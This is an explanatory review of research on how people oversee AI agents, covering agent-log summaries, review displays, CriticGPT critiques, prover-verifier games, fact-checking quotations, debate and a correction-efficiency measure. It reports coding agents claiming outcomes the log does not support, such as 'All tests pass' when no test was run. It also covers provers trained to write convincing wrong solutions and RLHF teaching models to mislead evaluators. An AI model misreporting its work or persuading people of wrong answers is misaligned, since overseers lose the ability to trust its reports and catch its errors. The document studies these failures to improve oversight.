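In the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A short text with citations explained the answer, and people could click on phrases to see the matching screenshots. The third listed the agent's assumptions and the requirements for the answer, with ticks next to the requirements the agent had met. Participants could still open the full log.

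| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 390 seconds |
| Text with citations | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

People judged answers most accurately with the list of requirements and assumptions, but they took a third longer. Citations were the most efficient. For every hour people spent on wrong answers, they judged about six correctly with citations, four with the list and three with the flowchart.

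These results are weak evidence for any ranking. Each summary had its own three tasks, which may have differed in difficulty. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23. Participants could also answer that they had insufficient information, and the researchers decided only after the study had begun to count this as correct for some tasks.

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". But an agent can make mistakes while carrying out a logical plan. A box labelled "Find the youth price" looks the same whether the agent found the price or guessed it. Similarly, "looked up the repair cost" could refer to the price of a gate or of a fence panel. A reader can judge from such a summary whether the method was sensible, but not whether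 each step worked. Adding more boxes would help only if they showed what the agent found.

A list of assumptions can make the guess explicit, for example "assumed that a gate costs the same as a fence panel". An entry like this is short and gives the overseer something specific to accept or reject.

People still needed to know what steps the agent had taken. One participant caught an error by noticing that the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had a child, which the task required. Others found the list hard to follow because it separated facts from the steps that had produced them. Participants turned to the full log eight times when using the list, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. On average, participants liked Magentic-UI's full display least, but the eight who also ranked the displays for checking answers put it first.

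### A summary linked to the log

For the third study, the researchers put the requirements and assumptions next to the full log. Clicking on one took the user to the relevant step in the log and highlighted part of the screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the original display for four and the new one for the other four.

| | Original display | Linked summary |
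|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to catch an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts in the second and third rows follow from the averages in the paper. People caught the same number of errors with either display, so the small gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms. They seem to have caught the errors about 40 seconds faster with the new display, though a difference of this size could be due to chance in such a small study.

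The rise in confidence is the most worrying result, because an overseer who feels sure has little reason to look again. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest the green ticks may have contributed. The ticks followed the agent's own account, so requirements it had mistakenly counted as met also got ticks.

Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves. This may have hidden differences between the displays that would matter in everyday use, when few people would make that effort.

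### What agents leave out of their own reports

Researchers wrote the summaries in these studies, but in practice an overseer usually relies on the agent's own report. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions, the reports contained a median of four claims and mentioned about 9% of the agent's actions on average.

That figure makes the reports look worse than they are. The method matched each claim to at most one action, so a report with four claims could cover at most four of 59 actions, or 7%. The claim "I updated all 12 files" would count as mentioning one action. An overseer also doesn't need to know about every file the agent opened. Still, the reports gave a poor picture of the work as a whole. When a language model tried to reconstruct from the report alone what types of action the agent had taken, its average F1 score was 0.20, where 1 is perfect.

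The share of actions a report leaves out is also a poor predictor of whether the developer will later change or remove the agent's code. Reports omitted only about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions in sessions where that happened than in other sessions.

The content of the reports may be a bigger problem. Agents' reports tended to match the log when the agents followed their plans, but tended to resemble the plan more than the log when they didn't. An overseer who checks the report against the plan may therefore find that they agree, even though the agent did something else. The comparison of reports, plans and logs used only six broad types of action, such as reading and writing, so it doesn't prove that the reports contained false statements. Departing from the plan also didn't make later corrections more likely, so it wasn't a sign of bad work.

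Some reports contained claims that the log didn't support. One agent wrote "All tests pass" after searching through the test files without running any tests. Another said it had pushed its changes to a shared copy of the code, but the log contained no such action. The researchers checked 99 claims by hand and found no supporting action for 63. They checked only claims that simple matching rules had failed to settle, so the unsupported share of all claims is probably lower.

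Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that software could mark any claimed outcome that no action in the log has verified. For example, "All tests pass" could become "All tests pass (no test run found)", which adds only four words and lets the overseer see immediately what to check. The idea fits what Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) heard when they interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents for *From Watching to Steering*. The users doubted agents' summaries and preferred a record based on actions they could observe.

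### Picking out the decisions that need review

A second model could also read the log and select what the overseer should see. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can find the decisions a user should check and the fewest log entries needed to judge each one.

For one test, the researchers took 100 real coding sessions in which the user had objected to something, and cut each one off before the objection. The model had to identify the decision the user objected to from the earlier part of the log. In one session, the agent's clean-up routine risked deleting saved data the user wanted to keep. The researchers also built a tool that sorts the log into groups before the model reads it, each containing a request, the agent's actions and its response.

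The eight models pointed to at least one of the right entries in 34% to 55% of sessions with the ordinary log and in 37% to 61% with the sorted log. Longer sessions were harder. For three of the models, the average fell from 67% in the shortest third of the sessions to 42% in the longest third, where sorting the log raised it to 53%.

The researchers also added their tool to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for five research tasks. In one, a test of a connection to an outside service passed only because the program reused a saved response. Codex mentioned this only when it had the tool.

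This approach could give overseers a short explanation that still includes the fault, but the experiments tested models rather than people. A model scored a hit if it found just one of the right entries, which may not be enough for a person to understand the problem. An overseer who assumes the list is complete may also not look for what it leaves out.

### Displays that make a log easier to use

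Several teams have tried to make logs easier to use without removing anything. Yan and colleagues built VibeTrace, which turns a coding agent's log into a chart linked to the details of each step. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) describes a display that separates an agent's reasoning, actions, files and use of time. *HANSEL* (2026) presents a tool for checking web agents. It shows the web pages the agent's answer depends on, highlights the relevant parts, and lets the user click and search within them.

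| Display | People | What they had to do | Accuracy, usual display → new | Average time, usual display → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeTrace | 20 | Answer questions about a log | 76% → 95% | 100 → 44 s |
| AgentGUI | 8 | Answer questions about a log | 80% → 93% | 145 → 90 s |
| HANSEL | 14 | Give the right answer to the agent's task | 75% → 82% | 168 → 130 s |
| Linked summary | 12 | Judge whether the agent's answer was right | 73% → 77% | 233 → 221 s |

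The last row repeats Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study. HANSEL's times cover only the tasks that people got right.

The gains were largest when people answered questions about the log. Readers of such questions know what to look for, and AgentGUI's quiz also included guidance on where to find the information. An overseer, however, usually starts without knowing whether there is an error. Part of AgentGUI's gain in accuracy also came from one participant who scored 50% with the usual display.

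HANSEL's experiment came closest to testing real correction, because people had to replace a wrong answer with the right one within five minutes. When the agent was wrong, they managed this in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 of 28 with the usual display, a difference too small to be strong evidence that HANSEL helps people correct errors. The evidence that it saves time is stronger. People often repeated the agent's steps in their own browser when they had the usual display, but with HANSEL they completed half of their successful checks without leaving the tool.

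Participants' confidence rose from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7, although their accuracy didn't clearly improve. HANSEL and the linked summary both seem to have made people faster and more confident without making them much better at catching errors. If that holds in larger studies, such displays will help overseers review more work per hour, but they won't make each approval much more reliable.

### Does detail on demand reduce the load?

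Designers often offer both a summary and a full log. In progressive disclosure, the user first sees a short version and can then open more detail. Designers of office software have used this idea since the Xerox Star, an early computer with a graphical display.

*Progressive Disclosure* (2018) proposed that explanations of AI start simple and give more detail when users ask for it. The idea came from studies of a program that rated what people wrote about their experiences. Some users first saw only the overall rating, and could then click a button labelled "How was this rating generated?" to see how individual words had affected it. One person who clicked had further questions, which suggested adding more levels of detail, such as how the developers had collected the data. The paper argues that this approach lets users decide when they want an explanation and keeps them from being overwhelmed.

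Anik and Bunt (2026), in *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, tested part of that argument with 32 people. Their explanations described an AI system's training data. They compared summaries with detailed versions, each shown either all at once or on demand. Participants then listed the system's strengths and weaknesses and rated it.

The detailed explanations took more mental effort, but people preferred them and felt that they understood the system better. Revealing the detail on demand did not effectively reduce the effort, though it made people feel that they had learned more. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026), a web page about the same project, instead reports that detailed explanations revealed in stages worked best and were about as easy as summaries. The published abstract is more reliable, and the researchers' later workshop paper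 is consistent with it.

In that paper, *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (2026), Anik and Bunt warn that participants may have overestimated how much they understood. Participants read some parts of the detailed explanations and skipped others. The researchers tried to measure actual understanding through participants' criticisms of the system, but found that people could draw different, equally defensible conclusions from the same facts. Nobody had to find or fix an error, and mental effort was only moderate even with the detailed version (3.5 out of 7). The results therefore count against the claim that detail on demand makes reading easier, but they don't show how it affects error correction.

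Designers also have to decide what to put at each level. *Better Together?* (2024) describes explanations with several levels of detail, with the deeper levels meant to be more difficult. Some participants said the information most critical to them was at the deepest level, where a reader who stopped at the summary would have missed it.

### Getting people to open the detail

The main objection to detail on demand is that many people never open it. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study, only half of the participants used the full log. Likewise, about a third of the people who could edit a CBM's concepts never did, and most people who could open sources for a language model's answers never opened one.

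A simple calculation shows why this matters. If an error is visible only in the detail, then:

chance of catching the error = chance of opening the detail × chance of finding the error once it is open

Suppose half of overseers open the log when it is available on demand, and 60% of those who open it find the fence-panel price. Then 30% of all overseers catch the error. If the company instead shows everyone the full log, some people will skim it, and perhaps 45% will find the error. Detail on demand then catches more errors only if over 75% of overseers open the log (0.45 ÷ 0.6). It may still be worth using because it saves time on claims where nothing is wrong.

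The calculation treats opening the log as a matter of chance, but people often have a reason. One participant in the first Magentic-UI study described starting with the summary and looking further "if I see signs of inaccuracy". This works only if the summary contains such signs. "Offered £85, based on the price of a fence panel" would give the overseer a reason to open the log, while "Offered the customer £85" would not. The summary therefore has to include anything the agent guessed, failed to find or did not verify, even if everything else stays hidden.

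Layout also affects whether people look at the details. Everyone used the log in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study, where the summary linked to it directly. With HANSEL, people went straight from the agent's answer to the web pages in 54 of 56 tasks. But all these participants knew their job was to check the answers. Some of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants said they would not make the same effort in everyday life, especially when little was at stake. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite interviews in which 17 developers described their oversight as spot checks and rules of thumb rather than full review.

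Designers can instead make people think before they accept an answer, an approach known as cognitive forcing. *Better Together?* describes an experiment with three versions, in which people saw the AI's decision only when they asked for it, only after making their own, or only after a wait. These measures improved the joint performance of people and AI, but users disliked them. Vasconcelos and colleagues noted that forcing can also lead people to reject more right answers.

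Its effect also varies between people and tasks. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, de Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) tested partial explanations and found that performance depended on the task's difficulty and on how much a person enjoys thinking hard.

Asking an overseer for their own answer first makes little sense when an agent has taken 59 actions, because the overseer would have to do the whole job. A question about one decision is more practical. Before sending the customer an offer, the gas company's software could show the overseer the question, "The price list has no entry for gates. Is the price of a fence panel acceptable?" The overseer could answer in a few seconds and stop the mistake.

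Magentic-UI already asks for approval before actions that it can't reverse, and participants liked its clarifying questions. But Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues expect that asking about every decision would be too burdensome. The software would have to choose which decisions to ask about, and even the best models in Sun and colleagues' test of real coding sessions pointed to a relevant log entry only 61% of the time.

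## Critiques and solutions written for human checkers

A model that reads an agent's log can point to an entry and also describe what seems wrong with it. A critique is a written list of faults in an output, so its length depends mostly on how many faults it lists. A critique of the gas company's agent might read, "The offer of £85 uses the price of a fence panel, but the broken item is a gate." The overseer can confirm this from two lines of the log.

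Much research on scalable oversight relies on this difference between finding a fault and confirming it. If confirming is much easier, people may be able to supervise work they could not review unaided. But a model can list faults that don't exist, and people have to spend time checking those too.

### Faults in summaries

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test at OpenAI of a language model trained to criticise summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. In one example, the summary placed the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the setting was a video game.

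People had to list every fault they could find in a summary, with no time limit. Some also saw up to eight critiques from the model and could adopt any of them with a click. Those who saw critiques listed about 50% more faults. Most of what they listed came from the model's critiques, and they edited only 15% of the critiques they adopted.

People might have been adopting false complaints, so the researchers also had some summaries written to mislead, each with a flaw that was hard to detect. The writers of these summaries then judged which complaints were valid and whether people had found the intended flaw:

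| Misleading summaries | No help | Model's critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Intended flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Share of complaints that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid complaints per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Invalid complaints per summary | about 0.23 | about 0.39 |

The last row follows from the two above it. About two thirds of the additional complaints were valid, so the longer lists were nearly as accurate as the short ones, but they contained more false complaints in total because they were longer.

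The help hardly changed how long people took, so this is one of the better results in favor of giving overseers more to read. People still missed more than half of the intended flaws, though.

The critiques also left out some flaws that the model could apparently detect but not describe. When the researchers used the model to pick the best of several summaries, its yes-or-no verdicts on whether a summary was flawed worked better than its written critiques.

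### Rewarding a longer list of faults

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to code. Their critic, CriticGPT, is a GPT-4-family model that reviews code written by ChatGPT. To train it, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe them. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, which predicts how highly a person would rate a critique, and then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

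In one example, a program was supposed to open only files inside the folder "/safedir". It checked whether the file's location began with "/safedir", which would also let in files from a folder called "/safedir-old". CriticGPT flagged this error, but it also flagged as a problem that the program opened files only for reading, which nobody had asked to change.

After training, the researchers added a search that controls how many complaints a critique contains:

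1. The search makes CriticGPT start by quoting a passage of the code, and generates four versions of the critique from there.
2. The reward model scores the four, and the search keeps the best two.
3. The search makes CriticGPT quote another passage in each of these two, and generates four continuations of each.
4. It repeats the scoring and extending until it has done four rounds, which produces 28 critiques in all (4 + 8 + 8 + 8).
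5. It picks the critique with the highest total score.

The total score adds a bonus for length:

total = reward model's score + bonus × number of quoted passages

Suppose one critique quotes two passages and another quotes five. With these invented scores, the size of the bonus decides which one the reader sees:

| Critique | Reward model's score | Passages quoted | Total, bonus 0.1 | Total, bonus 0.3 |
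|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.0 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Long | 0.4 | 5 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

McAleese and colleagues tried four bonuses, which produced critiques with an average of two, three, four or five quoted passages. A larger bonus made CriticGPT cover more of the serious problems, but also made it invent more bugs and raise more trivial objections. The reward model limits both side effects, since a long critique is chosen only if its score stays high enough. The researchers say they don't know which balance is best. It depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a missed bug.

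#### People, the model, and both

The researchers compared critiques by experienced contractors, by CriticGPT, and by contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique. The contractors took about 50 minutes per critique. These results are for bugs that earlier reviewers had found in ChatGPT's code:

| Written by | Coverage of serious problems | Invented or trivial complaints | Preferred to the critique of a person alone |
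|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Lowest | Fewest | – |
| CriticGPT alone | Higher | Most | 63% of the time |
| Person with CriticGPT | About the same as CriticGPT alone | In between | 60% of the time |

People who started from CriticGPT's critique mostly kept or deleted its comments, and less often added their own. For a given rate of false complaints, a person and CriticGPT together covered more of the serious problems than CriticGPT could alone. It is fine for a model to write a long list of complaints if someone with enough time and knowledge will shorten it.

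Most of these measures grade the critique rather than any decision based on it. The researchers came closer to measuring decisions when they had second reviewers rate answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first reviewer had called flawless. When CriticGPT claimed to have found a problem, a second reviewer who saw its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the answers first called flawless. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the first covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised, and those were probably worse to begin with.

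In a direct test of whether critiques improve decisions, contractors had 20 minutes to pick the right one of two solutions to a difficult programming problem, without running the code. Critiques of both solutions, written by an early critic that didn't use the search described above, did not significantly help. The researchers suspect that the critic couldn't find the bugs. They had generated many solutions per problem to get a right one, but only one critique of each solution. A critique of any length can't help with a fault that the critic missed.

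### Solutions that a weaker model can check

A critique adds a second text to the output. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) instead trained the model that solves the problem to write solutions that are easy to check. They first showed why this might be necessary. When they rewarded a model only for right answers to grade-school maths problems, it got more answers right, but its solutions became longer, because it solved each problem in several ways, and eventually almost unintelligible. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging these solutions as when judging those from a less heavily trained model.

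Their alternative uses a large model, the prover, and a small one, the verifier. In the main experiment, the verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. In each round, the verifier first learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover then writes solutions meant to convince the verifier, which should be correct when it is in the helpful role and incorrect when it is in the sneaky role. These solutions go into the verifier's training material for the next round, so that the same tricks no longer work.

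The reward depends on a solution's margin, which is the verifier's score for it minus the average score for solutions to the same problem in the same role:

| Solution | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|
| Right, above-average score | + margin | − margin |
| Wrong, above-average score | − margin | + margin |
| Any other | −1 | −1 |

The prover therefore gets no reward unless it is convincing. A version that put correctness first worked less well, possibly because the prover's two roles soon developed different styles, which the verifier could recognise without checking the mathematics.

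#### What people made of the solutions

The researchers gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution and collected about 16,000 judgements. Over the rounds of training, the contractors judged the helpful solutions more accurately and quickly. By the end, they judged these about as well as solutions from the starting model, which got far fewer answers right.

Training for checkable solutions raised accuracy only about half as much as rewarding right answers alone, a shortfall that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the final accuracies at 60% and 80% respectively. An overseer who can catch every error might accept a less accurate model, but nobody in this experiment was that reliable.

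The sneaky solutions also improved. In OpenAI's example, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. An early sneaky solution gets Shawna's age right but multiplies 5 by 9 and gets 36. A later one uses the father's multiple for Shawna, which makes her 15, and then correctly calculates that her father is 75. Anyone who checks only the arithmetic will catch the first mistake but miss the second.

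In a pilot study, ten contractors became worse at judging sneaky solutions over the rounds. The researchers consider the pilot potentially flawed because the contractors saw the rounds in order over a month and may have become more skilled or more tired.

The experiment does not show that short solutions are easier to check. The solutions people found hardest were long, but people judged solutions from the starting model and the fifth-round model about equally well. OpenAI's sample from the starting model solves the problem about Shawna in two lines, while the fifth-round sample shows how to get each person's age. The training seems to have removed text that doesn't lead to the answer.

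#### Separating the answer from the explanation

Kim and Lee tried to avoid the tax by dividing the work between two models. A solver learns only to get right answers, and a translator rewrites its solutions in a checkable form without changing the answer. The solver was right on 57.0% of test problems and the translator on 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for their own version of Kirchner and colleagues' method. They used much smaller models than OpenAI did, so they have shown only that the tax can be avoided in a small test. The translations became shorter and more structured with training, but no people checked them.

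A translation also doesn't show how the solver reached its answer. It can help someone approve the answer, as the line through Fok and Weld's maze does, but it can't help them find what is wrong with the solver.

Training on people's approval carries a different risk. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that an imperfect reward can teach a model to persuade evaluators even when it is wrong. When the researchers rewarded only right answers, or programs that passed every test, the model became more accurate, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. On questions about texts, this model's explanations were often so unconvincing that evaluators marked themselves unsure. This experiment and the one by Kirchner and colleagues both suggest that being convincing and being correct are separate qualities, and that a model will learn whichever one is rewarded.

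### Quotations without a verdict

An overseer who can't trust a model's argument may still be able to use what the model found. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind with a fact-checking model. The model takes a sentence from an AI's answer, splits it into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains what they imply for each claim, and gives a verdict on the sentence.

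The researchers ran the model many times on each of 1,918 sentences and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. The model was right on 87.7% of all the sentences, but on only 60.5% of the 280 where its confidence was 62% or lower. They wanted people to check these 280 sentences.

Ten groups, with about 72 people each, saw different parts of the model's work. Everyone could also search the web. The results for the 280 sentences include:

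| Shown to people | All | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | – | – |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Cases for both verdicts | 64.9% | – | – |

The figure of 45% follows from the others in its row.

Quotations alone helped people when the model was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the model's reasoning and verdict helped more when the model was right, but when it was wrong, people did much worse than with no help. The shorter version was therefore better for catching errors, even though the longer one contained the same quotations and so gave people everything they needed to reject the verdict.

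The evidence on overall accuracy is weaker. Quotations alone were significantly better than nothing, but not significantly better than quotations with reasoning and a verdict. The comparison also depends on how often the model is right. Compared with quotations alone, showing the verdict gained 6.7 points when the verdict was right and lost 19 when it was wrong. If the rates in the table held elsewhere, showing the verdict would give more right answers overall once the model was right more than about 74% of the time. Above about 76%, people who saw the verdict would be less accurate than the model alone.

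Shortening the help further, to search results alone, removed most of its value. The useful part was a selection of passages, usually a couple of sentences each, that people could compare with the claim.

Jain and colleagues then let the model decide wherever its confidence was above 62% and took a majority vote of people on the rest. This raised accuracy on all 1,918 sentences from 87.7% to 89.3% with unaided people, and to 91.3% with people who saw quotations. The researchers chose the 62% limit using the same sentences, which may have inflated both results. Some of the people who saw quotations had also had more practice.

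#### Practice removed the benefit

Practice raised the accuracy of unaided individuals on all the sentences from 75.1% in the first experiment to 82.7% in a later one with the same pool of people. On the 280 difficult sentences in the later experiment, quotations no longer helped, and showing people the full output with the model's confidence made them less accurate than giving them no help.

Most experiments on explanations involve people who are new to the task. They may therefore overstate how much an explanation helps practised overseers, and may miss some of the harm it does them.

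People who saw the verdict still followed it when it was wrong, even though they could double their hourly pay by being accurate. This is evidence against a simple version of the cost-benefit model of checking, but the bonus was for overall accuracy, and people may not have expected extra checking to earn it.

### Debate between two models

In a debate, two models (or two copies of one) argue for different answers and a person decides. Supporters hope each side will expose the other's mistakes. Jain and colleagues included a simple version (the last row of their table), in which people saw one full argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate.

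The version with arguments for both sides had twice as much text as the next-longest version and produced the lowest accuracy, though not significantly lower than no help. People did about as well as with no help both when the model was right and when it was wrong. They overrelied less than people who saw only one verdict with its reasoning, but they also didn't benefit from the good arguments. Jain and colleagues suggest that the amount of text may have made people stop reading, and note that they hadn't trained the model to argue for both sides.

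Arguing both sides seemed slightly more useful in Palod and colleagues' experiment with exam problems, where each side had at most 250 words. Neither experiment compared long debates with short ones, so the effect of length is still unknown.

Extra rounds of debate have not helped much in earlier work. Kirchner and colleagues mention an experiment in which two-turn debates between people did not make judges with limited time more accurate. According to Jain and colleagues, debate has helped mainly when the debaters knew something the judge did not, for example because only they had read the story. When the debaters had no such advantage, judges gained little, and more rounds did not help. This makes sense if debate helps by bringing evidence to the judge, since a second round may only repeat arguments about evidence the judge has already seen.

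### When does another item help?

Adding faults to a list helped people find flaws in summaries, but adding possible answers can have the opposite effect. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or a model was being deceptive. Some people had no help, while others saw up to three possible answers from Anthropic's model Sonnet, in random order and each with a short reason. A third group saw the task divided into smaller questions, and in at least one of the eight datasets Google's model Gemini had already answered most of these.

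The researchers took the most common answer from three people on each item:

| | No help | Three possible answers (Sonnet) | Smaller questions (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on all items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Right where Sonnet alone was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Right where Gemini alone was wrong | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but people corrected far fewer of the models' errors. Dividing the task into smaller questions raised average accuracy, even though it made people worse at correcting those errors. The researchers warn that the comparison is observational, so something other than the help may explain part of the difference.

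When the model's top answer was wrong but another on the list was right, people rarely chose the right one, even though they couldn't see which answer was the model's top one. Of those who picked a listed answer in such cases, only 11% chose the right one in a test about deception and 16% in a test about values. Spitzer and colleagues' radiologists had similar trouble with a list of five diagnoses.

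People may have few model errors to correct. Unaided people were right where Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all items. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), which covered a broader range of tasks, the share was 8.9%, and combining people's judgements with the AI's raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. Help that persuades people to agree with the model can easily prevent more corrections than it adds.

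No experiment directly compares a list of faults with a list of answers, but there is a plausible reason for the difference. Each fault refers to a particular place in the output, so the reader can look there and keep or delete the fault without deciding about the rest. The quotations in Jain and colleagues' experiment work the same way. But a reader choosing between three answers has to solve most of the problem, and each answer comes with an argument for it.

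This suggests a rule for length: another item is worth adding as long as it is likely to be true and the reader can check it separately. Suppose a critique of the gas company's offer has three items:

- "Step 33 enters the price of a fence panel, but the message mentions a gate."
- "The customer says the bill is paid, but step 34 doesn't stop the reminders."
- "The customer may be exaggerating the damage."

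The overseer can check the first two items against the message and the log, and fix each one whether or not the other is right. The third item may be true, but nothing in the record could confirm or rule it out. The overseer would have to ignore it or hold up a payment because of it, so the critique is better without it. A critique with only one item would be worse than one with two, because the customer would get the right amount but also another reminder.

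## Measuring correction efficiency

Some of the experiments described so far measured the errors people caught, others the minutes they spent or the edits they made, and few measured all three for the same people. An overseer deciding whether another 50 words of explanation are worth reading needs a single measure that combines them. Correction efficiency is the number of errors properly repaired, minus the harm of wrong corrections, per unit of overseer effort.

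### The parts of the measure

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *e* | Share of outputs that are wrong |
| *D* | Share of wrong outputs that the overseer detects |
| *L* | Share of detected errors whose fault the overseer locates |
| *R* | Share of located faults that the overseer repairs properly |
| *F* | Share of right outputs that the overseer reports as wrong (false alarms) |
| *M* | Harm of leaving an error in place |
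| *B* | Extra harm of a failed repair |
| *A* | Harm of a false alarm |
| *T*₁, *T*₂ | Average hours spent on a wrong output and on a right one |

The net benefit per hour is then:

[*e* × *D* × *L* × *R* × *M* − *e* × *D* × (1 − *L* × *R*) × *B* − (1 − *e*) × *F* × *A*] ÷ [*e* × *T*₁ + (1 − *e*) × *T*₂]

The first term is the benefit of successful repairs. The second is the extra harm of failed repairs, such as moving the message about the broken gate from Billing to Meter readings, where it may take longer to reach the right person. The third is the harm of false alarms. If an overseer can repair an output without locating the fault, for instance by redoing the work, a single success rate replaces *L* × *R*.

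Researchers need to measure the time people spend on right outputs separately from the time they spend on wrong ones, because most outputs are usually right. If one output in 20 is wrong and all take equally long to review, the overseer spends 95% of their time on outputs that need no correction. An explanation that helps people approve right outputs faster can then save more time than one that helps them find errors faster.

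### An hour of work or a batch of 40

Suppose one output in five is wrong, and overseers fix 80% of the errors they detect. With a short explanation, they take 30 seconds per output, detect 50% of the errors and wrongly flag 5% of the correct outputs. With a long explanation, they take 90 seconds per output, detect 70% of the errors and wrongly flag 10% of the correct outputs.

| | Short, one hour | Short, 40 outputs | Long, one hour or 40 outputs |
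|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 60 minutes | 20 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Outputs reviewed | 120 | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong outputs among them | 24 | 8 | 8 |
| Errors detected | 12 | 4 | 5.6 |
| Errors repaired | 9.6 | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| Errors left in reviewed outputs | 14.4 | 4.8 | 3.5 |
| False alarms | 4.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 |

If the overseer has one hour and an endless queue of outputs, the short explanation leads to more than twice as many repairs as the long one. If there are only 40 outputs, the long explanation leads to more repairs once the overseer has more than about 43 minutes.

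The one-hour comparison assumes that the company releases unreviewed outputs anyway. If it holds them back until someone has checked them, it may care more about the quality of what it releases. By that standard the long explanation is better, since errors remain in 9% of reviewed outputs, compared with 12% with the short one.

The example also leaves out the time it takes to follow up a suspected error. If that takes two minutes, whether or not the error is real, repairs per hour fall to 6.2 with the short explanation and 3.5 with the long one. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on food assistance payments in the United States, also uses the same checking time for true and false flags. Ordinary human review cost a median of 8.0 times as much as review that also used AI flags when each flag took 2.5 minutes to check, but only 4.2 times as much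 when each took 10 minutes.

### How much harm does a missed error do?

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts who receive the same AI draft. One checks it, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six. The second analyst looks more efficient if only time is measured, but the two wrong figures are still in that draft and someone will have to deal with them later.

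Lijo therefore measures harm in minutes of later work and calculates a break-even point, which is the time a method saves divided by the extra errors it lets through. He applies this measure to an experiment in which consultants worked on a problem that GPT-4 handled badly. Those who used GPT-4 after an introduction to prompting saved 11.5 minutes on average, but were wrong 24.5 percentage points more often. Using the model was worthwhile only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to fix.

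In the batch of 40, the short explanation saves 40 minutes but leaves 1.28 more errors, so the two explanations break even if each remaining error wastes about 31 minutes. If each false alarm wastes five minutes, the break-even point rises to 37.5 minutes per error. The next table shows the net benefit in minutes. It subtracts review time for the batch but not for the hour, because both explanations use the full hour.

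| Harm of a missed error | Batch, short | Batch, long | Hour, short | Hour, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 4 | −31 | 72 | 29 |
| 37.5 minutes | 92 | 92 | 336 | 152 |
| 60 minutes | 164 | 193 | 552 | 253 |
| 600 minutes | 1,892 | 2,612 | 5,736 | 2,672 |

More serious errors strengthen the case for long explanations when the number of outputs is fixed, but when time is fixed they make short explanations even more preferable, because each additional repair is worth more. Using longer explanations when the stakes are high is therefore a bad policy for an overseer who has an endless queue, if the outputs they don't reach go out unchecked.

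False alarms can reverse the result for the batch too. The long explanation leads to 1.28 more repairs but also 1.6 more false alarms. If every false alarm turns a right output into an equally harmful wrong one, the long explanation does more harm than good, however much time the overseer has. If errors are rarer, with one output in 20 wrong, a repair has to do as much good as about six false alarms do harm before the long explanation is better.

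The detection rates in this example are fixed, but overseers can also decide how long to look. In Lijo's model of checking, a well-informed worker responds to a more accurate AI by checking for less time. The share of outputs released with an error stays the same until the AI is so accurate that checking no longer pays. That share is approximately:

average time to find an error ÷ (cost of a missed error − cost of repairing it)

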